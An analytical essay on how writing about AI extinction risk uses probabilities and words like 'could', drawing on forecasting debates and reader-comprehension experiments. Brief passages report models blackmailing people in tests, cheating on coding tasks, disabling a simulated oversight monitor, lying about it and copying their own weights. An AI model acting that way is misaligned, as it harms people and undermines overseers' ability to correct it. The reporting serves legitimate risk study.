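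An online appendix to the book describes real cases, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler. Yudkowsky and Soares present these as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all very human, so the cases better fit the theory that models have human drives. This is a fair point about where the behaviour comes from, but it is only mildly reassuring, because a superintelligence with the worst human motives could also kill a great many people.

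The two sides also disagree about what friendly behaviour shows. Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies train AI systems to sound friendly, so sounding friendly is weak evidence that they are friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer with the example of a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. They say it is "logically possible" that she plans to poison everyone, but not plausible without specific evidence. The example works because we know from experience that people who bring cookies are almost never poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence, so neither side can assume that its view is the default.

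Yudkowsky and Soares do make a claim about likelihood here, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote. They write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it. They also say that most of the goals that could make an AI pretend to be friendly would lead to disaster if it pursued them hard enough. But, as with Bostrom's argument, a count of possible goals can't be turned into a probability without a premise about how training selects among them. Yudkowsky and Soares try to supply that premise by comparing training with evolution, which selected our ancestors for having children but produced people who use contraception.

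Barnett and colleagues think the comparison between training and evolution fails. Evolution can change only the genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life, while training adjusts every part of an AI's network directly. They think training is more like a person's upbringing, and that someone raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too. This objection addresses the right part of the book's argument, because the step from "could" to "will" depends on how predictable training is.

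They are less convincing when they call the theory unfalsifiable, because the thesis would be false if somebody built a superintelligence with present methods and people survived. They mean that the theory makes no testable predictions about today's weaker systems, so nobody can check it before it is too late to matter. They reported in November 2025 that people had rarely if ever caught AI systems plotting to kill everyone, although they thought the theory would most naturally predict such plots. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the real test to come only when an AI is strong enough to succeed. If they are right, readers have to judge the thesis almost entirely on its theory, which makes an unhedged conclusion harder to justify.

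### The case for plain speech

Yudkowsky defended the book's tone to Semafor, in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, saying, "Humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist." He accepted that it might put some people off, but thought that at some point someone "just has to say what's actually happening".

Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on Astral Codex Ten, described a long disagreement between MIRI and more moderate campaigners. The moderates think cautious language keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might respond to a clear one. Alexander noticed that each side sincerely believes what it says and also happens to think its own message is better publicity.

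If Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain, adding "might" to sound reasonable would misstate their belief. One commenter suspected Carlsmith of choosing a low figure for a similar reason, and nobody can accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of that. But plain speech doesn't justify leaving out a condition that they do believe in and repeat in interviews. "If anyone builds it with present methods, everyone dies" is just as blunt as the actual title, and it would have told people who never open the book that the authors think there may be a safe way to build it.

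## Refusing numbers in advice to governments

Yudkowsky distrusts invented probabilities, yet he is nearly certain that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, share his distrust but draw a very different conclusion. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that governments should not base decisions on anyone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such forecasts as academic work or as a help to companies making private decisions.

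They first argue that a probability has no authority of its own. If the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They think people forget to ask for evidence about AI because most probabilities come from some method, and people assume that the ones about AI do too.

### Three ways to reach a number

The most familiar method is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of a crash from the records of similar drivers, and the answer might vary by 20% depending on which drivers count as similar. Forecasters call such a set of cases a reference class, and choosing one is harder in politics. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, points out that Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. People estimating the risk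 of extinction from AI have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

A forecaster can also calculate from a theory. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can extrapolate from records of thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. This works because asteroids are a purely physical system. The nearest equivalent for AI is to estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. That assumption is much less well supported, and it has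 no bearing on whether people would lose control.

That leaves personal judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They consider the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the best exercise of its kind, but the estimates of its AI experts and superforecasters still differed widely. When they looked at the participants' reasons, they found the sort of speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity.

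Their criticism applies most to the later steps of the argument. They say that forecasters especially lack quantitative models of what happens after someone builds powerful AI. There is at least some evidence about computing costs and commercial incentives, which bear on Carlsmith's early premises. There is hardly any evidence about the last three, and the superforecasters who reviewed his premises disagreed with him most about those.

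### What a government has to justify

A government that acts on a forecast has to explain it to the people it restricts, because they can't ignore it as they could the odds on a horse race. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a rule against releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify. Such a rule would hurt the people and companies that benefit from open models, and they could fairly ask why they should make this sacrifice to prevent a speculative danger.

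This test requires more than accuracy. A government would fail it by relying on a forecaster with excellent instincts who was right about AI but could not explain why.

They also doubt that numbers help officials understand what experts believe. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling themselves that. They say experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They strongly disagree with the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, but they prefer its blunt public warning, which contains no probability, to such numbers.

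### A hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who can't explain her number can't rely on her record instead, because a record can't expose a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%, so he says 1% even when the true probability is one in a million.

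They then estimate how many forecasts each would have to make before F had a 95% chance of scoring better. They get about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. They get about a trillion with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

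Both figures assume that F and G answer *different* questions. In any 10,000 questions, only about 100 have a true probability below 1%, and on the other 9,900 the two forecasters follow the same rule. If their questions differ, one of them will happen to get more surprises among those 9,900, and this luck hides F's small advantage on the other 100. If they answer the same questions, as competitors in a tournament can, their scores on the 9,900 are identical and the luck cancels. With the logarithmic score, and G's minimum of 1% written as ε = 0.01, the rough calculation is then:

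F's average advantage per question = ε²/4 = 0.000025

Variance of the difference per question = ε²/4 = 0.000025

Questions needed = 1.645² × 0.000025 / 0.000025² ≈ 108,000

The 1.645 is the expected lead, in standard deviations, that F needs for luck to put G ahead only 5% of the time. The same method gives about 81,000 questions for the Brier score. The number of questions needed therefore falls from a hundred million to about a hundred thousand with one score, and from a trillion to slightly under a hundred thousand with the other.

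Even 108,000 overstates the difficulty, because an examiner can ignore the questions on which F and G agree, leaving about 1,080. An examiner can also check G without F, by collecting the questions to which G gave the same low probability and counting how many of the events happened. If none did, the run may be too long to put down to luck. The table shows how many independent questions in a row would have to end without the event for such a run to have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the forecaster's probabilities were correct.

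| Forecast given to every question | Questions in a row without the event |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

A forecaster's track record can show that they overestimate rare events if they keep giving probabilities of 1% or 10% to things that almost never happen. Many published estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are at least that high. But distinguishing a probability of one in 100,000 from one in a million would take far more forecasting questions than anyone is likely to collect.

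Their argument about similarity is better. Skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another, so we wouldn't believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens were about to land. A forecaster could likewise be right about hundreds of unlikely wars and bankruptcies and still be badly wrong about AI. Nobody can score the extinction forecast itself either, because nobody would survive if it came true.

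They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people with a high p(doom) may be more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic score pushes forecasters towards higher estimates, because anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

The point about the score is less persuasive. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The logarithmic score rewards her for reporting the average, about 1.1%, which is eleven times her median. But the average is also the right figure for a single bet, as it was for Bates's simulated results, so the score isn't rewarding exaggeration.

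### Two defences of numbers

Scott Alexander had already defended probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He imagines a team of experts reporting on whether people can land on Mars by 2050. If their leader says only that it is "very unlikely", the same phrase could describe reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, although reaching Andromeda is far less likely than reaching Pluto. Percentages provide a hundred distinct words for likelihood, in an order everyone knows.

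Alexander denies that a probability has to show how much the speaker knows. He would give heads a 50% chance on a fair coin, and also on a coin he suspects is biased if he doesn't know which way. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence he has can ask him. He is less convincing when he says that a person who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, since that answer depends on how one lists the possibilities. But he adds that nobody is in that position, since we know, for example, that most technologies don't destroy the world.

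Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree that people can give probabilities to unique events. They object to how unreliable these probabilities are and to what governments might do with them. "Ask me" is a good rule for two people in conversation, but a government that wants to ban something has to publish its reasons. "Several thoughtful people guessed 10%" may not be enough to justify the ban to the people it would burden.

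An employee of Metaculus, a forecasting website, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, arguing in part that words are worse than numbers. The reply cited the essay as describing the risk as "negligible", which read too much into the word. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that governments should choose policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", which leaves open how large the risk is.

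The reply's best example was Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the weeks before it, one headline said that Moscow "probably won't" attack and another that Russia "will not", while President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". Metaculus forecasters gave it 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion came on 24 February. Unlike the phrases, the numbers show when opinion changed and by how much. But this was a geopolitical question that was settled within three months, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters have skill at such questions.

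In another example in the reply, someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a huge cyberattack carried out with AI at 1%. If the attack happened, she would raise her extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack times one in a thousand is already one in 100,000, ten times her starting estimate. She could consistently raise it to one in 10,000 at most. Nobody would have noticed the mistake if she had said "negligible" and "more worried", so it is a good argument for using numbers to check one's own thinking, though not for using them to persuade the public.

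### Confidence that the risk is low

Several readers of the essay asked whether the uncertainty also applies to claims that the risk is low. If the evidence can't support an estimate of 10%, it can't support a confident "very low" either. Narayanan and Kapoor also tell governments to reject policies that restrict AI development, because they consider such policies unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk". That is itself a claim about likelihood, and it also lacks a reference class, an established theory and a forecaster with a proven record. They promised to argue for it in a later essay.

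In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor defend treating the two sides differently. They argue that people who use high estimates to justify limits on freedom have to defend those estimates. That is a reasonable rule about who must argue first, but it doesn't reduce the danger. Someone who might die in an AI disaster could also say that the government is exposing her to it because of controversial beliefs that a reasonable person can reject.

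Governments can't entirely avoid judging how likely a disaster is, because their choices imply an answer. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. If a government weighs expected costs, the rule is worth having when the chance of disaster is above 0.2%, and a government that turns it down is acting as if the chance were lower. The government needs to know only whether the chance is above or below 0.2%, not whether it is 1% or 10%, and that is much easier to argue about in public than a precise p(doom).

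The policies that Narayanan and Kapoor favour would pass this test even if the risk were zero, because they are meant to be worth having anyway. One reader suggested a second test, that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. A policy that passed both tests would suit someone who had no idea how high the risk was.

Another reader added that two people who both say 5% may be assuming very different amounts of precaution, which is a reason to distrust the numbers. An asteroid forecast can leave out human efforts to deflect the asteroid, and a climate forecast can assume that nobody tries to cut emissions. But it is hard to say what "AI without any precautions" would mean, because AI companies work on making their systems controllable, since customers want products that follow instructions.

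### Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report

Narayanan and Kapoor still see a use for forecasts of milestones, such as benchmark scores or effects on the economy. Both later contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), Kapoor as a member of the writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser. The report, a long piece of advice to governments, assesses what AI can do and what dangers it poses, with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It uses numbers for milestones and avoids them for catastrophe. Their involvement doesn't show that either has changed his mind or endorses every line, since the report carries a disclaimer that the text may not represent any individual contributor's views.

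One milestone forecast is about AI speeding up its own development. Specialists in forecasting AI gave a median 20% chance that, over the next few years, six years of progress would happen in two, while superforecasters gave 8%. Bengio and colleagues report both figures and say who gave them.

They give no probability for losing control of AI, which they call "a risk with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". They define a loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". In the executive summary and glossary, they use the milder phrase "no clear path" to regaining control, which could cover cases that people eventually fix. They report that some experts find a loss of control implausible, whereas others think it likely enough to "merit attention" because the harm could be so severe.

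This shows that experts disagree, but not by how much. Two experts who both put the chance of extinction at 1% could be in opposite camps, because one thinks 1% is enough to merit attention for an outcome that bad and the other calls it implausible. "Some" and "others" don't show how many experts are in each camp either, since the sentence would be true whether one expert in twenty were worried or nineteen.

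Surveys could have filled part of this gap. AI Impacts had already published the spread of researchers' answers to its questions on extinction or disempowerment. Reporting that spread would have shown what researchers believe without committing anyone to a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor would object, since they think policymakers should ignore such surveys. But readers are less likely to mistake a wide spread for a measurement than they are a single median.

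The contributors might have struggled to agree on a single figure. Bengio, who chaired the project, has put the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe at 20%, according to Alexander. The senior advisers included Hinton, who has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and Narayanan, who thinks governments should not base policy on such numbers.

Bengio and colleagues explain what the experts disagree about. A loss of control would require AI systems that are able to undermine human control, tend to do so, and are deployed where they have the opportunity. These conditions resemble Carlsmith's premises without the probabilities. A minister can work out which condition she doubts and ask for evidence about it, but she can't calculate an overall risk unless she supplies the probabilities herself.

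There is laboratory evidence for some of the conditions. When researchers told AI models to achieve a goal "at all costs", the models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to a new server. These results show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur outside a laboratory or whether a system could combine all the abilities it would need over a long period. Bengio and colleagues, relying on evidence published before December 2025, say without hedging that current systems lack the capabilities for a loss of control.

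The missing probability is awkward because Bengio and colleagues define risk in their glossary as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". In the executive summary, they hope institutions will act in proportion to both. For loss of control, however, they give governments a description of the severity and a warning that the likelihood is unusually ambiguous. They acknowledge the problem by listing the lack of "uncertainty estimation" among the gaps in the evidence.

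The chapter on risks also opens with a caveat that including a risk doesn't necessarily imply it is likely, severe or in need of government action. Like an epistemic-status note, this caveat is easily separated from the claims it qualifies, since the section on loss of control begins about 30 pages later. The sentence about experts disagreeing is harder to lose because it is inside that section. At least one summary by lawyers, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, mentions that experts' views on the likelihood vary widely.

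### What "could" tells a reader

Neither the introduction nor the glossary of the international report ties words such as "likely" to percentages. The IPCC's scale does, as did the table Kent made to remedy the confusion over "serious possibility".

| Wording | Kent's proposal | IPCC scale | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" (Kent), "very likely" (IPCC) | 93%, give or take about 6 points | 90–100% | No figure given |
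| "Probable" (Kent), "likely" (IPCC) | 75%, give or take about 12 points | 66–100% | No figure given |
| "Chances about even" (Kent), "about as likely as not" (IPCC) | 50%, give or take about 10 points | 33–66% | No figure given |
| "Almost certainly not" (Kent), "very unlikely" (IPCC) | 7%, give or take about 5 points | 0–10% | No figure given |
| "Possible", "could" | No odds, because the analyst has no basis for any | Not on the scale | No figure given |

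The lack of a scale matters most where the international report uses words like "likely". Bengio and colleagues write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks" and that safety measures "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents". The second claim sounds close to certain, since a single incident would make it true, while the first may express a much weaker expectation. An IPCC author would have had to choose "likely", "very likely" or something stronger for each claim.

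They also write that a loss of control "becomes more likely" if AI systems have goals that conflict with what people intend. This gives the direction of the change but not its size. The statement would be true whether the chance rose from 1% to 50% or from one in a million to two in a million.

"Could" has several meanings in the same document. It describes what is technically feasible in the claim that the computing power used to train the largest models "could grow 125-fold by 2030" without running into hard limits on energy, chips or data. Elsewhere it expresses ignorance. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models could help novices develop biological weapons, so they released them with extra safeguards. The companies didn't need odds to make that decision, because they considered being unable to rule out the danger reason enough.

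"Plausible" covers just as wide a range of probabilities. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) supplied four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In one, progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960. In the others, it slows, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at mental work. The analysis treats all four as plausible, and Bengio and colleagues report little agreement about which is most likely. All four could be called plausible if each had a 25% chance, or if one had a 70% chance and the others 10% each. The accompanying policy advice is to plan for several of the scenarios, so it doesn't depend on these odds.

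When Kent's analyst writes "possible" without a modifier, an informed reader can infer that the matter is important and that the analyst has no basis for giving odds. If an IPCC report uses "could" instead of "likely", a reader can infer that its authors didn't assign the outcome a likelihood, at least in that sentence. In the international AI report, "could" shows only that the contributors don't rule the outcome out. No rule told them when to use "likely", so readers can't infer from its absence alone that the outcome is improbable.

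A scale wouldn't necessarily have produced a probability for loss of control. Under the IPCC's guidance, when scientists poorly understand the processes behind an outcome, authors should describe how much evidence there is and how far experts agree, without giving a likelihood. Loss of control would probably be rated "limited evidence, low agreement", which is roughly what Bengio and colleagues write at greater length. Defined terms would have been more useful for the labour market, cyberattacks and other subjects on which they have better evidence. Even then, printing the definitions might not be enough, because readers in experiments with the IPCC's terms often didn't interpret them as defined.

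## What experiments show about how readers take these signals

In IPCC reports, "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%, but many readers take it to mean a higher one. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, a 2022 review by Dhami and Mandel, cites a study in which readers' interpretations of the IPCC's terms agreed with its definitions only 28% of the time. Printing the numerical range in brackets after each term raised agreement to 54%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) had asked volunteers what probabilities they thought sentences from IPCC reports conveyed, and also found that including a range in the sentence helped.

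Readers tend to take words for high probabilities to mean something lower than the author intended, and words for low probabilities to mean something higher. In one study that Dhami and Mandel describe, people who saw a 2-in-100 chance of a drug's side effects expressed only in words overestimated it, compared with people who also saw the number. Readers misinterpret words for chances below one in ten especially badly.

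Most of the disputed estimates of extinction from AI are in that low range. The superforecasters' 0.38%, the AI experts' 3% and Carlsmith's original 5% would all be "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. Replacing the numbers with that phrase would hide the thirteenfold difference between the lowest and the highest, and would probably make all three sound more likely than the forecasters meant.

Researchers have also tried putting the definitions outside the sentence, in a table readers could open or a box that appeared when they pointed at a word. Only about half the participants used these aids. This is discouraging for Kent's remedy, a table at the front of a report, which is even easier to ignore.

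Phrases that express similar probabilities can also direct readers' attention differently. "There is a small probability that AI will kill everyone" makes people think about how it might happen, while "AI is unlikely to kill everyone" makes them think about why it might not. Swapping the phrases could therefore change what readers worry about, even if they would give the same percentage for both.

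Dhami and Mandel report that people usually prefer to express their own uncertainty in words but to get other people's in numbers, especially when the decision matters. In the studies they cite, participants initially found speakers who used words and speakers who used numbers equally credible. This is some evidence against Ezra Klein's suspicion that a percentage makes a writer look unusually rational. But Klein was complaining about percentages placed above thousands of words of confident argument, and the studies didn't test that.

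### "Can" and "possible"

In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) showed people product test results, such as the lifetimes of a hundred laptop batteries. A few batteries lasted only 1.5 hours, a few lasted 3.5 hours, and most were in between. When asked to write natural sentences about the product, people wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5, the longest time in the test. They did the same with bad outcomes.

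In a further experiment, people who read statements with "can" thought the outcomes described were fairly likely, although speakers had used the word for rare extremes. Teigen and Filkuková call this a "communication paradox".

Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, found the same pattern with "possible". They showed 50 people on Amazon's crowdworking site bar charts of how long batteries lasted, how much weight dieters lost and how far jeans shrank in the wash. Participants completed one sentence about what was certain and one about what was possible, and could add a phrase such as "at least" or "up to". Before the experiment, 43 Norwegian psychology students had estimated the probability a speaker would have in mind when calling it "certain" or "possible" that a battery would last three hours.

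| Sentence | Value most people chose | Phrase most people added | Students' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is certain that …" | The lowest (76–80% of people) | "At least" (75–79%) | 92% |
| "It is possible that …" | The highest (73–77%) | "Up to" (72–80%) | 53% |

In earlier experiments of this kind, only 5–10% of the batteries had reached the highest value. A speaker looking at the chart would call that value possible, and a listener without the chart might think it had about a 50% chance. Teigen, Juanchich and Filkukova found in *Verbal Probabilities* that speakers also preferred high values with several other phrases, including negative ones.

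The table compares different people, so it doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. A later study of sea-level rise tested the same people in both roles. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) reports that the participants first looked at a range of forecasts and chose a rise of 45 cm, which had a frequency of 10%, as a "possible" one. They then estimated that this rise had a 50% chance of happening.

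Reading "possible" as an upper limit doesn't seem to explain why people's estimates were too high. On that reading, "it can last 3.5 hours" means "it can last up to 3.5 hours", so nearly every battery fits the description and a high probability is correct. The phrases people added in the 2013 experiment support this reading. But when Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen asked how people understood such predictions, only a minority read the value as an upper or lower limit, and that reading wasn't associated with higher probability estimates.

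The harms AI might do also range from a nuisance to human extinction. If writers use "could" as people did with batteries, they will apply it to the worst outcome they take seriously, however unlikely. They would then write "AI could kill everyone" to describe how bad things might get, but some readers would think they meant that the probability was sizeable.

Speakers also choose which extreme to mention based on who is listening. In an experiment on flat rents, people named the highest rent an owner could ask when talking to a prospective landlord, and the lowest rent a flat could cost when talking to someone looking for one. Someone who tells investors that AI could cure most diseases and tells regulators that it could end civilisation may likewise be choosing the extreme that each audience cares about, so neither statement shows which outcome the speaker expects.

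In the 2013 paper's last experiment, the preference for extremes appeared with verbal probabilities but not with numerical ones. A writer who means 5% therefore has a good reason to write "5%" instead of putting the probability in words.

### People overestimate ordinary predictions too

These results depend partly on the experimenters choosing the word. Juanchich and colleagues, in the first experiment of their 2023 paper, asked 114 British participants to fill in both blanks in the sentence "It is … that the battery in a Comfor computer will last for … hours". Most picked the most common duration and called it "likely", "expected" or something similar. Only 15% of the statements were about extreme durations, and only 4% used "possible".

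People still overestimated the chance that their prediction would come true. They put it at 64% on average, when about 30% of the batteries or jeans had the value they had chosen. About a quarter of the answers made no sense and were excluded, so the exact figures are doubtful. But 121 Americans who chose from lists gave similar estimates, 67% for the batteries and 61% for the jeans.

The words "can" and "possible" therefore don't fully explain the inflated estimates. Once people have a particular outcome in mind, they may give it too much probability whichever word introduces it. This is worrying for a scenario like AI 2027, which takes the most likely year and describes it in detail. A reader who knows that 2027 is only the mode could still think it about twice as likely as the writers do.

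Asking for counts instead of probabilities may help people estimate likelihood. In another experiment, 225 people chose a range of durations and estimated both its probability and how many of the 145 tested batteries fell within it. Their counts correlated more strongly with the true figures (0.85) than their probabilities did (0.44). The question about counts referred them to the graph, so some of the difference may come from reading a chart rather than making a prediction. Forecasters of AI risk have no such graph to show readers, but they can still express a probability as a count, such as "in 51 of a thousand possible futures".

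Juanchich and colleagues also found that people judged extreme and middling predictions equally correct, but thought the middling ones more useful and the extreme ones more interesting. An editor choosing a headline therefore has a reason to prefer the extreme prediction, and can use it without printing anything false.

Filkukova and Teigen (2012), in *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, asked people in five experiments how often effects that products such as cosmetics and drugs "can" have would occur. People thought harmful side effects were more frequent than benefits. The gap was smaller when both the good and the bad effects were side effects, so it can't be explained simply by bad news sounding more likely.

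They also found that "can" made a benefit more persuasive than the corresponding statistic did, but made a risk less off-putting. So readers of a warning about AI might overestimate how probable a "could" is and still find it less alarming than an accurate number.

### "If" read as "and"

Some people judge a conditional claim as though it asserted both of its parts. In *Conditionals and conditional probability*, Evans, Handley and Over (2003) told participants how many cases of each kind there were (for example, how many cards had a given colour and shape) and asked how likely an "if … then" statement was to be true. About half gave the conditional probability, which is the probability of the second part given the first. Most of the others gave the probability that both parts were true. In *The meaning(s) of conditionals*, Oberauer and Wilhelm (2003) found the same two answers, with a minority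 giving the second.

A pack of 100 cards has 20 yellow cards, 15 of which have a circle. Someone draws a card and says, "If it's yellow, it has a circle." The conditional probability of a circle, given a yellow card, is 15 in 20, or 75%. Anyone who answers 15% has divided the number of yellow cards with circles by the whole pack, so the answer is low mainly because yellow cards are rare.

Readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could make the same mistake. A reader who doubts that anyone will build a superintelligence may judge the book's thesis unlikely for that reason alone, even though the thesis is only about what would happen if someone did.

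If the author supplies the number, the mistake can instead make the forecast sound worse. For example, Marcus Williams gave a 70% chance of extinction only on the condition that nobody regulated AI or coordinated a slowdown. A reader who takes "if" to mean "and" will think he gives a 70% chance that nobody does either and humanity dies out.

The card experiments can't show how often this happens with real arguments. Some participants may have understood the sentence but stopped once they had found the cards that fitted both parts, because working out a conditional probability takes an extra step. But readers of a long article about AI are under no more pressure to take that step than the participants were. Writers can make the step easier by giving the probability of the "if" part next to the conditional.

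### Caveats, trust and summaries

News headlines have little room for conditions, so the strength of a claim often depends on a single verb. Adams and colleagues (2017), in *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines*, had people rate or rank headlines by how strongly they implied that one thing caused another. Readers distinguished three levels. "Makes" and "increases" were strongest, "can make" came next, and "might cause", "linked to" and "associated with" were weakest.

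An editor who changes "might" to "can" strengthens the headline, although both words can express a mere possibility. Readers didn't consistently distinguish "might cause" from "associated with", even though only the first suggests a cause, so choosing carefully between them in a headline may not change what readers understand.

In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott and colleagues (2019) tested longer caveats, such as a call for further research. Readers found the findings more tentative in news stories with these caveats than in stories without them, but found both equally interesting. An editor who deletes such a caveat to keep readers' attention may therefore make the story less accurate without making it more interesting.

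Admitting uncertainty reduced readers' trust only slightly in experiments by van der Bles and colleagues (2020), though writers may fear losing that trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but the small drop in their trust in the figures and the source came mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A numerical range reduced trust less than a general statement that the figure might be higher or lower.

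Most of those figures were about the present, such as the number of people out of work. Readers know that somebody counts the unemployed, so a range looks like an ordinary margin of error. A range of 1% to 40% for an AI catastrophe, like the one Carlsmith got from his low and high premises, might convince them that nobody knows how likely one is. That conclusion would be reasonable, and it would partly justify any loss of trust in the central estimate.

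People who read only a summary miss any caveat it leaves out, and software now writes many summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Three of the models drew broader conclusions than the original in 26% to 73% of cases. In a separate comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. Asking the models to be accurate didn't solve the problem.

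The typical error was to turn a finding about the patients in a trial into a statement about patients in general. This is similar to turning "could" into "will", because both remove a limit the authors set, but a model might make one error often and the other rarely. The study also tested models from 2025 or earlier, so its percentages may not apply to current ones. It does show that readers can't infer from a summary's fluency that it kept the authors' qualifications.

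### From batteries to extinction

Participants in these experiments mostly read about household products, medicine, public statistics or the climate, so it is risky to apply the numbers to AI. The batteries had known frequencies, which let experimenters say that an estimate of 64% was too high, but there is no agreed frequency for extinction from AI. An experiment could still show whether readers had misunderstood the author if the author had stated a credence.

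Many people already have a view about AI, whereas few have strong opinions about how long an invented brand of battery lasts. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is absurd won't decide it is 50% likely just because an article calls it "possible". Dhami and Mandel note that people assign different numbers to the same term in different contexts. For example, people gave higher numbers to intelligence analysts' terms below the middle of the scale when the terms described failure instead of success. If that carries over to writing about AI, "unlikely" will sound more probable in a sentence about an AI disaster than in one about a cure found by AI.

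The length of the text matters too. Most participants saw a sentence, a headline or a short story, but Bostrom's readers had a whole book in which to learn how he used "might". That could help them interpret his hedges, but it could also make the hedges less effective, because a catastrophe can become familiar over several hundred pages.

The direction of an effect is therefore more likely than its size to hold in writing on AI risk. Some readers will probably take "could" to mean a higher probability than the writer intended, and putting numbers beside words will probably help only some readers. The share of readers who understand "unlikely (10%)" in an essay about superintelligence may well differ from 54%.

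### The intelligence-explosion paper of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers warned that AI systems might soon greatly speed up their own development. They included Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), defines an *intelligence explosion* as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. News outlets in several countries covered the paper within days, and their coverage shows how reporters repeat wording of different strengths.

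Chan and colleagues make their strongest claim about automation, writing that AI systems "are on track" to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and "possibly all of it". They write that the explosion itself "could" happen, and conclude that there is "a coherent pathway" to one that is "consistent with the existing evidence". A pathway can be free of contradiction without being consistent with the evidence, so this is closer to calling the explosion plausible than merely coherent. They don't call it probable or give odds.

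They also report that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest that AI will automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. According to a note, this extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, which has doubled about every three months since 2024. METR usually counts a system as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. A company would hardly consider its projects automated at that success rate, so the word "tentative" is warranted even if the trend continues.

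The figure that attracted most attention is a conditional one. If AI takes over all AI research, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation measures the quality of AI software by a quantity A and assumes that the effective number of AI researchers grows in proportion to it. Then

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

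where c is a constant, λ measures how much extra research labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The ratio r = λ/β decides what happens. If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

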